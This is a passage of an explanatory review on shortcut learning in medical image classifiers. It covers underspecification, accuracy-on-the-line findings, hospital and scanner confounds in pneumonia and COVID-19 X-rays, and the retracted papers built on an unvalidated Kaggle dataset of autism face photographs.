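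Worst-group accuracy can be too optimistic as well. It is measured on one particular mix of pictures within the group, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) found that it dropped notably for most training methods when the rare group in Waterbirds contained a different mix of species. Scores on small groups can also be too high by chance. In most of the datasets in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), each rare group had only two validation pictures for choosing between models. A model that guesses gets both right a quarter of the time, and the chosen models did much worse on the test set than on the validation set.

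All of this also requires someone to name the cue in advance, which can be impossible in medicine. For example, networks can tell a person's sex from a brain scan using features that clinicians generally cannot identify (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*).

### Identical scores, different models

Two networks can have the same accuracy on the internal test set and still behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with about the same accuracy on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Even if one of those models would work well in a new setting, internal accuracy alone gives no basis for choosing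 it.

In the ward example, by contrast, the best model for the training data uses the background, so every copy should fail in a similar way. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. When a training procedure is underspecified, arbitrary choices such as the random starting weights affect which cues the network uses, and some copies fail much more than others. A developer can look for underspecification by training several copies and checking whether their scores vary widely on shifted data.

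D'Amour and colleagues tested 50 copies of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. On the ordinary test set, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Copies that did slightly better on the ordinary test set did not reliably do better on the pixelated pictures.

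Accuracy varied much less on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show familiar objects in varied settings. It averaged 25.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Yet two copies disagreed on about 51% of the pictures on average, compared with about 25% for ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object. The lower accuracy explains some of this disagreement, because two networks that are both wrong can give different wrong answers.

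D'Amour and colleagues then tested two medical classifiers designed for actual use. The first detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. They made ten copies that differed only in their random weights at the start of fine-tuning, the stage in which a pretrained network adapts to a particular task. They trained the copies on photographs from four types of camera and kept a fifth type for testing.

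The AUROC varied more between copies on the fifth camera than on the standard test set. Small samples vary more by chance, and the fifth camera had only 287 pictures against 3,712 in the standard set, but a test that allowed for the sample sizes gave a p-value of 0.007. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the fifth. Calibration is how closely a score of 0.7, for example, corresponds to a 70% frequency of disease. A clinic with the fifth camera could therefore refer quite different numbers of patients at the same threshold, depending on which copy it received.

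The second classifier identifies skin conditions from photographs. D'Amour and colleagues compared the accuracy of ten copies on each skin type in the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). Accuracy varied more between copies for types II and IV than for the whole test set. To check whether small samples could explain the larger variation, they shuffled the skin-type labels and recalculated it. The p-value was 0.29 for type II and 0.03 for type IV.

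The skin result is weak evidence. D'Amour and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and they reported p-values for four skin types. In four independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time. The retinal result is more convincing, but it concerns one new camera and ten copies of one model. Together with the ImageNet results, it shows that testing one copy on a new camera does not establish how well a retrained copy will do there, even if the two have the same internal accuracy.

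### Accuracy on the line

Across models that differ more widely, internal accuracy often predicts accuracy elsewhere very well. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from simple statistical methods to modern neural networks. They tested each model on data from the same source as its training data and on data from elsewhere, then plotted one accuracy against the other. For many pairs of datasets, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line.

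The line appears most clearly after a transformation. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy elsewhere}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{internal accuracy}) + b ,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the two datasets but not on the model. Take $a=1$ and $b=-0.8$ as an invented case. An internal accuracy of 95% becomes 1.645 on the transformed scale. Subtracting 0.8 gives 0.845, which corresponds to an accuracy of 80% elsewhere. A better model with 97.5% internally would reach about 88% elsewhere. Both models lose accuracy when they leave home, but the better one stays better.

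For 219 ImageNet models tested on a newly collected version of ImageNet, the line relating accuracy on the original test set to accuracy on the new one explained 99.6% of the variation in transformed accuracy. For satellite pictures from later years, it explained 98.4%. The fit was looser for camera traps in new locations, at 88.1% for pretrained networks and 53.6% for networks trained from scratch. In tests on several of the datasets, training a model for longer or on more pictures from the same source raised both accuracies along the same line.

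Miller and colleagues compared models across a wide range of internal accuracy, while D'Amour and colleagues compared copies whose internal accuracy was practically identical, so their results don't conflict. A line can fit the whole range well without predicting which of two models with equal internal accuracy will do better in a new place.

A developer can use the line to choose between models. But Baek, Jiang and colleagues point out in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that the developer can't use it to predict a model's accuracy elsewhere without labelled data from there, because $a$ and $b$ are unknown.

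### When the line breaks or reverses

Miller and colleagues found the clearest medical exception in Camelyon17. Models with 95% accuracy at the hospitals used in training ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new one, so the 78.3% in the table above is one result from a very wide range. The variation remained after they averaged each model over ten training runs, so random seeds did not fully explain it. Strong data augmentation (randomly altering the training pictures) reduced the variation but did not remove it.

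The ward example shows how a shortcut can turn the line around. Suppose that each of several models follows the background in a share $w$ of photographs, chosen at random, and follows pallor in the rest. As before, the background is right in 95% of photographs at the hospital and in a share $q$ at a clinic, while pallor is right in 80% at both. Then

$$\text{hospital accuracy}=0.95w+0.80(1-w),\qquad \text{clinic accuracy}=qw+0.80(1-w).$$

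As a model's reliance on the background, $w$, rises from 0 to 1, its accuracy at the hospital rises from 80% to 95%. Its accuracy at the clinic depends on $q$, the reliability of the background cue there. If $q=0.9$, clinic accuracy also rises, from 80% to 90%, and a plot of clinic accuracy against hospital accuracy slopes upward, even though the best model relies entirely on the background. If $q=0.5$, clinic accuracy falls from 80% to 50%, and the most accurate model at the hospital is the least accurate at the clinic. The slope changes sign at $q=0.8$, where the two cues are equally reliable at the clinic.

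*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* makes this argument more generally. It concludes that test accuracy and accuracy elsewhere do not have a strong positive relationship on benchmarks where the misleading correlation reverses outside the training data.

### Do these benchmarks test for shortcuts?

Many researchers were encouraged by the linear relationship between test accuracy and accuracy elsewhere. If models that score better internally nearly always score better elsewhere, then shortcuts that help in one place and hurt in another might be rare in practice. Ordinary training also often did as well on these benchmarks as methods designed to handle shifts in the data.

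Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that a benchmark can test for harmful shortcuts only if the shortcut changes enough between training and test that relying on it reduces accuracy. A benchmark that meets their conditions should not show a strong upward line. Most current benchmarks show one, so they conclude that these benchmarks are unsuitable for measuring dependence on shortcuts. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports their advice to prefer benchmarks without the line and not to average results over several datasets.

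Similar but narrower complaints came earlier. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that the satellite benchmark tests networks on pictures from later years without reversing the correlations in the training data. Waterbirds and CelebA include misleading correlations, but their test pictures don't come from new places.

An upward line does not prove that a benchmark lacks a harmful shortcut, or that the models ignore one, because the pattern also depends on which models are compared. Suppose every model in the ward example follows the background half the time, and the models differ only in how well they recognise pallor, with accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%. They then score 82.5%, 87.5% and 92.5% at the hospital, and 60%, 65% and 70% at a clinic where the background is useless. These scores lie exactly on an upward line, even though the shortcut has stopped working and every model loses 22.5 points.

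In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which outside pictures each model got right. An algorithm then searched the outside pictures in each benchmark for a subset on which models with higher internal accuracy did worse. The researchers used some of the models to choose the subset and different ones to check the result.

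Researchers trained models to detect any abnormality in chest X-rays, using four collections for training and a fifth for testing. The correlation between internal and outside accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 test X-rays, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000, about 77% of the total. The correlation was also negative on a subset of about 40% of the pictures from one Camelyon17 hospital. In PACS, a benchmark of drawings and photographs, the largest subset with a negative correlation held only 6% of the pictures.

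An algorithm that searches for subsets of pictures with a negative correlation will usually find some, so their existence proves little. The search is less likely to explain their size, and the chest X-ray result held when the pictures were chosen using models of one design and checked using models of another. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the pictures that models misclassified most often had a correlation near zero, so the chosen subsets are not simply the hardest pictures. Wrong labels could still contribute to the negative correlation, because a better model is less likely to match a wrong label.

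It is also unclear which cues are responsible. Salaudeen and colleagues found that models with better overall scores did worse on patients with pleural conditions (which affect the lining of the lungs) and on those with an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest, which contains the heart). The selected X-rays also differed from the full set in the patients' sex and race and in how often medical devices were visible. These differences suggest possible shortcuts but don't establish that the models used any of them.

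The disagreement is partly about which correlations count as spurious. The paper discusses another view, that a correlation is not spurious if it helps on the outside data as a whole. That standard may be reasonable for a photo search engine, but it is a poor one for a diagnostic classifier, because patients in the affected subset get worse results however good the average is. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* suggests that hospitals could use such subsets to improve a model for their own patients.

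### Pretraining and larger models

Pretraining a network on many more kinds of pictures might make it rely less on incidental features of one hospital's collection, but the evidence from before 2025 is mixed. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their test with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million pictures. BiT averaged 52.0% on ObjectNet, twice the score of the ResNet-50. But the copies' accuracy still varied under some shifts, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points on low-contrast pictures, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet changed the line relating test accuracy to accuracy elsewhere for camera-trap pictures, but not for satellite pictures. On Camelyon17, pretraining did not make internal accuracy a better predictor of accuracy at the new hospital.

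Newer models learn from pictures paired with text, so they can classify a picture by matching it to a written description, without further training. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested such models on the subsets where ordinary networks had shown a negative correlation. For these models the correlation was positive, ranging from 0.62 on a benchmark of everyday objects to 0.94 on the chest X-rays and 1.00 on Camelyon17.

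Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as progress. Nobody had trained the image-text models specifically on the "internal" pictures, so both sets may have been equally new to them. Many of the datasets are public, so the models may instead have seen both sets during pretraining. In either case, comparing the two sets can't measure how accuracy differs between familiar and unfamiliar pictures.

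*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested more directly whether image-text models can learn to resist misleading cues, by fine-tuning two models that answer questions about pictures, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct and Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, on examples of such cues. As the number of different cues in the training examples grew, both models improved on kinds of cue they had not seen but got worse on ordinary pictures without a misleading cue. They may have got worse because they learned to avoid the obvious answer, which would be another shortcut. Both models are small by current standards, so larger ones may not show the same trade-off.

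Li and colleagues remark that more varied training data can help by including kinds of data that were previously outside the training distribution. For health predictions, this would require photographs with diagnoses or blood values from many clinics, not just more photographs from the web. A pretrained network fine-tuned on the ward photographs can still lower its loss by using the background.

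### Texture or shape

Researchers also disagree about which cues image networks generally rely on most. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues reported that networks trained on ImageNet rely mainly on texture. They made pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People mostly classified this picture as a cat, while the networks tended to classify it as an elephant. Training on pictures with randomised textures made the networks rely more on shape and improved their accuracy on some distorted pictures.

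Burgert and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They argue that when a picture's cues conflict, the network's answer can match only one of them, so it shows which cue has more influence but not how much the network relies on either. They suppressed shape, texture or colour one at a time and measured how far accuracy fell. By this measure, the networks depended mostly on local shape (the outlines of small parts), not on texture.

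The results do not necessarily conflict, since a network could prefer texture in a forced choice and still lose more accuracy when local shape is removed. Pretraining also complicates the comparison. Li and colleagues cite findings that large pretrained image generators favour shape more strongly when used as classifiers, but caution that the extra training data may be the cause. The preference also varies by field, and Burgert and colleagues found that networks for medical images relied more on colour. Colour can indicate a condition such as anaemia, but it also changes with the camera and the lighting.

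## How cues unrelated to disease enter medical images

A medical image contains traces of how staff made it, such as the type of scanner, the patient's position and any labels or ink. These traces often correlate with the diagnosis because hospitals examine their sickest patients in particular departments and on particular machines, and because researchers often collect images of ill and healthy people separately.

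### The hospital and the scanner

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained networks on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and kept a smaller collection from Indiana for external validation. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

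A network trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two combined, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from NIH alone. The combined score can exceed both because AUROC compares every ill person with every healthy one, including people from different hospitals. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia and only 20% of those without. If a share $a$ of ill people and a share $b$ of healthy people have some yes-or-no cue, the cue alone gives an AUROC of

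$$0.5+\frac{a-b}{2},$$

which is about 0.86 for $a=0.91$ and $b=0.20$. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they ranked the test patients by hospital and ignored the X-rays altogether.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. It relied partly on the metal tokens that technicians place in a corner of the picture to mark left or right. But when the researchers divided each NIH X-ray into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 regions on average, so covering the token would probably not have hidden the hospital.

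To test whether a neural network that detects pneumonia uses clues about which hospital an image came from, researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC at the two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
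|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more an X-ray's hospital revealed about the diagnosis, the better the network did on internal tests. In Indiana the network seemed to do worse as the hospital revealed more, but this result is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia and the 95% confidence intervals for the highest and lowest scores there overlap (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730). The network trained on all the data from both hospitals scored 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for networks trained at one hospital. So pooling the hospitals' data may well have produced a better network, though not one as good as the score of 0.931 suggests.

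The hospital where an X-ray was taken predicted its pneumonia label partly because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. Mount Sinai's X-rays also came from sicker patients, since most were taken with portable scanners, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department.

Training and using a network at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's X-rays with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images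 by hand.

Such a cue changes when a hospital buys a new scanner, updates its image processing or moves a machine to another department. Scores go up and healthy people get false alarms if the new images resemble those from the place with more pneumonia, while the network misses pneumonia if they resemble those from the place with less. When all the images change in the same way, everyone's score may shift by a similar amount, so the AUROC can stay the same even though the old threshold now flags far too many or far too few patients.

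### Ill and healthy people from different sources

Mount Sinai and NIH both had patients with and without pneumonia. But early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups trained networks on collections in which all the ill people came from one source and all the healthy ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a collection by combining NIH's 112,120 X-rays, all from before the pandemic, with 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients that volunteers had gathered from scientific publications and websites. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

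Networks trained on this collection did very well on the internal test set but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained networks on the Spanish X-rays, expecting fewer shortcuts because the ill and healthy people came from the same region. These networks also did well on their internal test set and poorly on the other collection. The Spanish X-rays of people without COVID-19 came from one hospital, while those of people with it came from several, and the two sets were taken in different periods.

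A network could also fail on X-rays from other sources because the disease looks different in them. X-rays in publications, for instance, probably show unusually clear cases. DeGrave and colleagues tested this by counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, and the drop in performance remained. Simpler models did no better. Shortcuts are therefore the most likely explanation, though this conclusion rests on ruling out alternatives.

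DeGrave and colleagues also warned that an external test set can contain the same shortcut as the training set. They found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from both new and familiar hospitals. As an invented example, suppose staff at two hospitals X-ray 80% of people with COVID-19 from front to back, but only 30% of people without it. A network that recognises only the beam's direction would have an AUROC of 0.75 at both hospitals, so external validation would appear to confirm that it works. At a clinic that X-rays everyone in the same way, its AUROC would be 0.5. The warning also appears in the journal version of the study, which HealthExec quotes.

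Not all COVID-19 X-ray collections have the same flaws. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that test whether positive and negative X-rays can be told apart by sharpness or contrast alone. They could be told apart this way in COVIDx, an early collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. The tests cover only these two cues and can miss others, such as a difference in how ill patients were positioned.

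In use, a network receives X-rays from one hospital at a time. If they look like the NIH pictures, it will tend to miss COVID-19, because none of the training X-rays with that look were positive. If they look like the pictures from publications, it will tend to raise false alarms.

COVID-19 collections differ in so many ways at once that it is hard to say how much any one cue contributes. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) therefore controlled the cue themselves. They used breast MRI scans from more than 900 cancer patients at one university hospital. Each scan consists of about 250 slices, and the network had to decide whether a slice contained a tumour. In one training set, every slice with a tumour came from a scanner with a 1.5-tesla magnet and every slice without one from a 3-tesla scanner. The validation set had the same pairing, but the test set, which contained slices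 from 150 randomly chosen patients, did not.

Two networks of different designs scored 99% on the validation set but 52% and 55% on the test set. Networks trained on randomly chosen patients scored between 77% and 82% on the same test set. Ten repetitions with different patients gave similar results. According to Won and colleagues, people can't see which scanner produced a slice, so a radiologist checking the training images would not have found the cue.

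In another version, all the slices with tumours faced up and all those without faced down. The networks scored 100% on the validation set and 52% on the test set. The figures for each class suggest that they missed about 95% of the tumours and cleared every healthy slice, presumably because the test slices faced the way that had meant "no tumour" in training. (The paper labels these figures predictive values, but they behave like sensitivity and specificity, since their average matches the accuracy.)

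In *SpurBreast*, the cue is always paired with the same diagnosis by design. The pairing was also perfect in the pooled COVID-19 collections, so in both cases the networks had no exceptions to learn from.

### Traces of treatment

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung with air around it, and doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a network trained on the NIH X-rays to detect pneumothorax and other conditions. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. He then labelled the test X-rays by whether a drain was visible.

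In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain. The network's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. When it predicted a collapse, it was right 90% of the time if there was a drain and 60% if there was not.

The drain may not account for the whole difference. Doctors often leave a small collapse to heal without a drain, and small collapses are harder to see. An AUROC of 0.77 is well above chance, so the network had probably learned something about the lung itself.

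The difference still matters because the patients without a drain are the ones who need the diagnosis. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that a pneumothorax can be fatal if untreated but is usually harmless once treated. A rule based only on drains would find 80% of the collapsed lungs in this test set but none in people who have just arrived at an emergency department. It would also raise a false alarm for a patient whose lung has re-expanded but who still has a drain.

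Testing at another hospital might not reveal that a network relies on drains to detect collapsed lungs, because doctors everywhere use drains to treat them. Zech and colleagues argued more generally that a network that exploits medical routines may work equally well on archived images from many hospitals and still be of little use. Archives contain X-rays taken before and after treatment, whereas a diagnostic tool is mostly used on patients who have not yet been treated.

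Zech and colleagues suggest that portable scanners could similarly mislead a network trained to detect pneumonia. Patients too ill to leave their beds have pneumonia more often, so the network might give every portable X-ray a higher score. It would then raise false alarms for people who are bedridden for other reasons and miss pneumonia in people who walk in.

Whether a trace of treatment is a shortcut depends on what the network is meant to detect, as with a smoker's face. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also trained a network to sort X-rays of bones and joints into normal and abnormal. Its AUROC was 0.98 for abnormal X-rays with metal hardware, such as surgical screws, and 0.76 for those with degenerative joint disease. Less reliable labels for joint disease probably explain part of the gap. Hardware counts as abnormal in this collection, so it is a valid cue for this task. The same network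 would be misleading as a detector of new fractures, because it would give a high score to a healed bone with a plate in it.

### Marks added by staff

The markers for left and right on an X-ray are unrelated to the patient's health, but they can determine a network's prediction. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The network's computed odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative X-ray and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. For comparison, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive X-ray's odds as much, and only four raised the negative X-ray's odds more. The experiment shows how strongly the markers can affect predictions for a particular pair of images, but not how often they change a diagnosis.

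Photographs of skin can contain ink, rulers and coloured stickers. Achara and colleagues list surgical skin markings among the cues that networks that analyse skin images have exploited. Surgeons draw on the skin to show where they will cut, so ink is likely to be more common beside lesions a doctor already considers suspicious.

Suppose ink appears beside 30% of the melanomas in a training set and 5% of the harmless moles (these numbers are also invented). If the network treats ink as independent of the mole's appearance, ink multiplies the odds of melanoma by six. A mole with a 5% probability of melanoma based on its appearance would then get a probability of 24% with ink beside it and 3.7% without. The main error would therefore be false alarms, particularly at a clinic where staff mark every mole before photographing it. In photographs from people's own phones, where ink is rare, the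 network would miss slightly more melanomas.

A ruler would have the same effect if doctors placed it mainly beside lesions that worried them. A coloured sticker that appeared only in photographs of harmless moles would have the opposite effect, so a melanoma next to one could get a falsely low score.

### Sex, race and age

With every marker and sticker removed, a medical image would still contain information about the patient. Achara and colleagues report that networks can predict race from several kinds of image in which human experts see no sign of it. For knee X-rays, ZME Science reports accuracies of 92.1% for race and 98.7% for sex.

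A network can use a person's group to predict disease if the disease is more common in one group's training images. Suppose 60% of the people from group A in those images are ill, but only 20% of those from group B. The odds of illness are 1.5 for group A and 0.25 for group B. For two scans that look equally healthy, a network that recognises the group can therefore compute odds six times as high for the person from group A. This is useful if the disease is that much more common in group A wherever the network is used. If the difference comes from how researchers recruited people, healthy members of group A get false alarms and ill members of group B go undetected. The same happens if doctors diagnosed group B less often because its members had less access to care.

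A network can recognise a group without using it to make a diagnosis. Achara and colleagues found in earlier work that networks trained to detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans exploited sex and race. They also cite research in which encoding age or sex did not always lead networks to make unfair predictions.

Won and colleagues tested two traits of this kind, ethnicity and menopausal status, with their breast scans. In one training set, all the slices with tumours came from white patients and all those without came from Asian patients. Their networks scored 85% and 81% on the validation set but 72% and 71% on the test set. Networks trained on a similar number of randomly chosen patients scored 77% and 79% on the test set. Pairing tumours with menopausal status gave test accuracies of 71% and 69%. These losses are much smaller than those caused by the magnet, even though the traits also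 matched the label perfectly in training, probably because ethnicity and menopause are harder to read from a slice of breast tissue than the strength of the magnet, which affects the whole image.

Foundation models, which developers adapt to many tasks, could spread such cues more widely. *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that a shortcut in a pretrained model's features can pass to every diagnostic tool built on them.

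### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

In 2024, researchers at Dartmouth Health, an American hospital group, trained networks to predict from a knee X-ray whether the patient avoided beer or refried beans. They used more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of knee disease. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an AUROC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. Some news reports wrongly presented these figures as accuracies of 73% and 63%.

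The researchers do not believe that eating beans changes the knee, and according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, they also rule out chance. The X-rays came from several clinical sites, and ZME Science reports that a network trained to identify the site was 98.2% accurate. Networks could also identify the scanner's manufacturer and the year of the X-ray. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by members of the same team, described a potential shortcut of this kind in predictions of patient outcomes.

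Under the formula for a yes-or-no cue, an AUROC of 0.63 requires only that one recognisable trait be 26 percentage points more common among people who avoid beans than among people who eat them. A clinic in a region where few people eat refried beans could account for much of that difference. For beer, the difference would have to be 46 points, which is a lot for a single trait, but a network can combine sex, race, site and anything else it can read from the image.

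Some of these traits are proxies for what is being predicted. If men drink more beer than women, for example, a model that predicts beer drinking from sex may still work in another country. A model that relies on the clinic or the scanner would be useless at a new clinic with a single scanner. Both models would make their errors on people who differ from the rest of their group, such as men who never drink.

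When the researchers corrected one by one for differences such as the manufacturer or the site, the networks found other patterns. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* calls these attempts only marginally successful. Health Imaging quotes the researchers' caution that a network's ability to learn the year or the site does not prove that it used them to predict beer drinking. The study shows that shortcuts were available and that a direct sign of beer drinking was very unlikely, but it doesn't identify which cues the networks used.

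Readers doubted the result about beans because it was absurd. If the same X-rays had predicted kidney function with an AUROC of 0.73, the evidence would have been no better, but many people would have believed that the network had discovered a new sign of kidney disease. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* makes the related point that the associations a network finds are not evidence of a cause. To claim a new sign of disease, researchers would at least have to show that the image predicts the target better than the patient's age, sex and race, the clinic, the scanner and the date alone. Zech and colleagues made this kind of comparison by ranking patients by hospital alone, and the hospital accounted for most of their network's apparent skill. Even if an image passes this test, it may contain a cue that nobody thought to record.

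## Diagnosing autism from face and retinal photographs

Clinicians diagnose autism from behaviour, but differences in brain development could conceivably also show in the face, which develops at around the same time as the brain before birth, or in the retina, which is an extension of the central nervous system. Researchers have trained networks to identify autistic children from photographs of faces and retinas. In the best-known studies, though, the photographs of autistic children came from a different source from those of other children.

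### A face dataset from the web

In 2019, a retired engineer named Gerald Piosenka downloaded photographs of children's faces and uploaded them to Kaggle, a Google-owned site where people share data for machine learning. The collection held more than 2,900 photographs, half labelled autistic and half not. Tim Kersjes, head of research integrity at the publisher Springer Nature, worked out where they came from. In a statement in Becker's Behavioral Health's *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset*, he says the autistic half came from websites related to autism and the control half from across the internet. The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications* gives the fullest account of what happened after the upload.

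None of the photographs comes with a clinical record. Dorothy Bishop, an emeritus professor of developmental neuropsychology at Oxford, points out that nobody can confirm whether any of the children is autistic without knowing who they are. Photographs on a website about autism may well show siblings of autistic children or models from a picture agency, and some of the control children may be autistic.

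Accuracy on this collection measures agreement with Piosenka's labels, so wrong labels would lower the score of even a perfect detector of autism. Suppose that 10% of the children in the autistic half are not autistic and 3% of those in the control half are (both figures are invented). A perfect detector would then agree with 90% of the labels in one half and 97% in the other, or 93.5% overall. A network that recognised which kind of website a photograph came from could agree with all of them. Beyond a certain point, a higher accuracy would therefore be evidence that the network had learned something other than autism.

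The other problem was consent. When a Kaggle user raised it, Piosenka replied that the photographs were all publicly available and asked how anyone could be "more ethical than to try to foster early detection". Gail Alvares, who studies autism at the Kids Research Institute Australia, says that putting a picture online does not mean agreeing to its use in research.

Kaggle removed the collection in or before May 2022 for violating its terms of service, but Piosenka put the files on Google Drive, and other users uploaded copies. *Burt! This bloke won’t Kaggle!* (Smut Clyde, 2026), a polemical blog post about research based on Kaggle data, reports that one copy had grown to 3,374 images. The copies that Springer Nature had found disappeared from Kaggle only after The Transmitter asked Google and Piosenka about them.

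### The retractions

By then, at least 90 publications had cited some version of the dataset. Springer Nature came across it in autumn 2025 while looking into two papers that used Piosenka's photographs. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, had reported one of them for "tortured phrases", odd substitutes for standard terms that can indicate machine-written text. The publisher searched its catalogue and decided to retract 38 papers, conference proceedings and book chapters, and to take all but one of them offline, leaving only details such as the title and the retraction note.

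According to Medical Brief's *Why dozens of autism publications were retracted* (2026), nearly all of the retractions were complete by March 2026. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers had attached expressions of concern to 25 articles, but dozens of papers from other publishers still had no warning.

Other publishers retracted papers one at a time, for nearly identical reasons. In its *Retraction* (2025) of a paper on diagnosing autism from faces, *PLOS One* explained that nobody appeared to have validated the diagnoses and that it was unclear whether the children's guardians had consented. Four of the six authors disagreed, and the other two did not respond directly or could not be reached. Three more retractions followed in 2026, and the papers' authors disagreed with each. In May, Frontiers issued its *Retraction* (2026) of a face-classification paper. In August, Wiley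 and the Institution of Engineering and Technology published their *RETRACTION* (2026) of a comparison of several networks. In October, *Brain Sciences* published *RETRACTED* (2026), the notice for a 2021 paper by Akter, Ali and colleagues.

Most of these notices record that the authors disagreed but don't give their reasons. The *Retraction* (2025) of a second *PLOS One* paper, about recognising emotions in autistic children's faces, includes them. The paper's authors replied that they had used the Kaggle data in good faith, had followed what they considered standard practice in computer science, and had not known of any problem. That is a reasonable defence against a charge of misconduct, but the diagnoses are still missing. Frontiers' *Retraction* (2026) of a paper on robot-assisted therapy, however, notes that its authors agreed with the retraction.

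Kersjes suggests that computer science journals may be less alert to ethical and privacy problems than journals in psychiatry or paediatrics. He says editors and reviewers, rather than automated filters, should catch a dataset like this. Dominy, in *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset*, puts more hope in enforced systems for tracking where data come from.

In Smut Clyde's harsher explanation, many of the papers came from paper mills, which sell fabricated research, and their authors may never have trained a network. The tortured phrases fit this explanation for one paper but provide little evidence about the other ninety. The same post describes a Kaggle collection of "stroke" faces that included celebrities and photographs labelled as Bell's palsy, a different cause of facial paralysis. Kaggle removed the collection after a dental journal complained about copyright, according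 to Retraction Watch's *Journal retracts, republishes paper on Long COVID treatment trial*.

Researchers still use the autism photographs. *AI-driven neuroanalytic modeling for mental health*, published in June 2026, uses an "Autistic Children Facial Dataset" of 2,936 images. Judging by its size and description, this is probably a version of the same collection. The paper acknowledges that the dataset lacks details of the children's age, sex and ethnicity and of the cameras and lighting, and that this could introduce bias. It proposes using better-documented data in future work.

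### What the face networks may have learned

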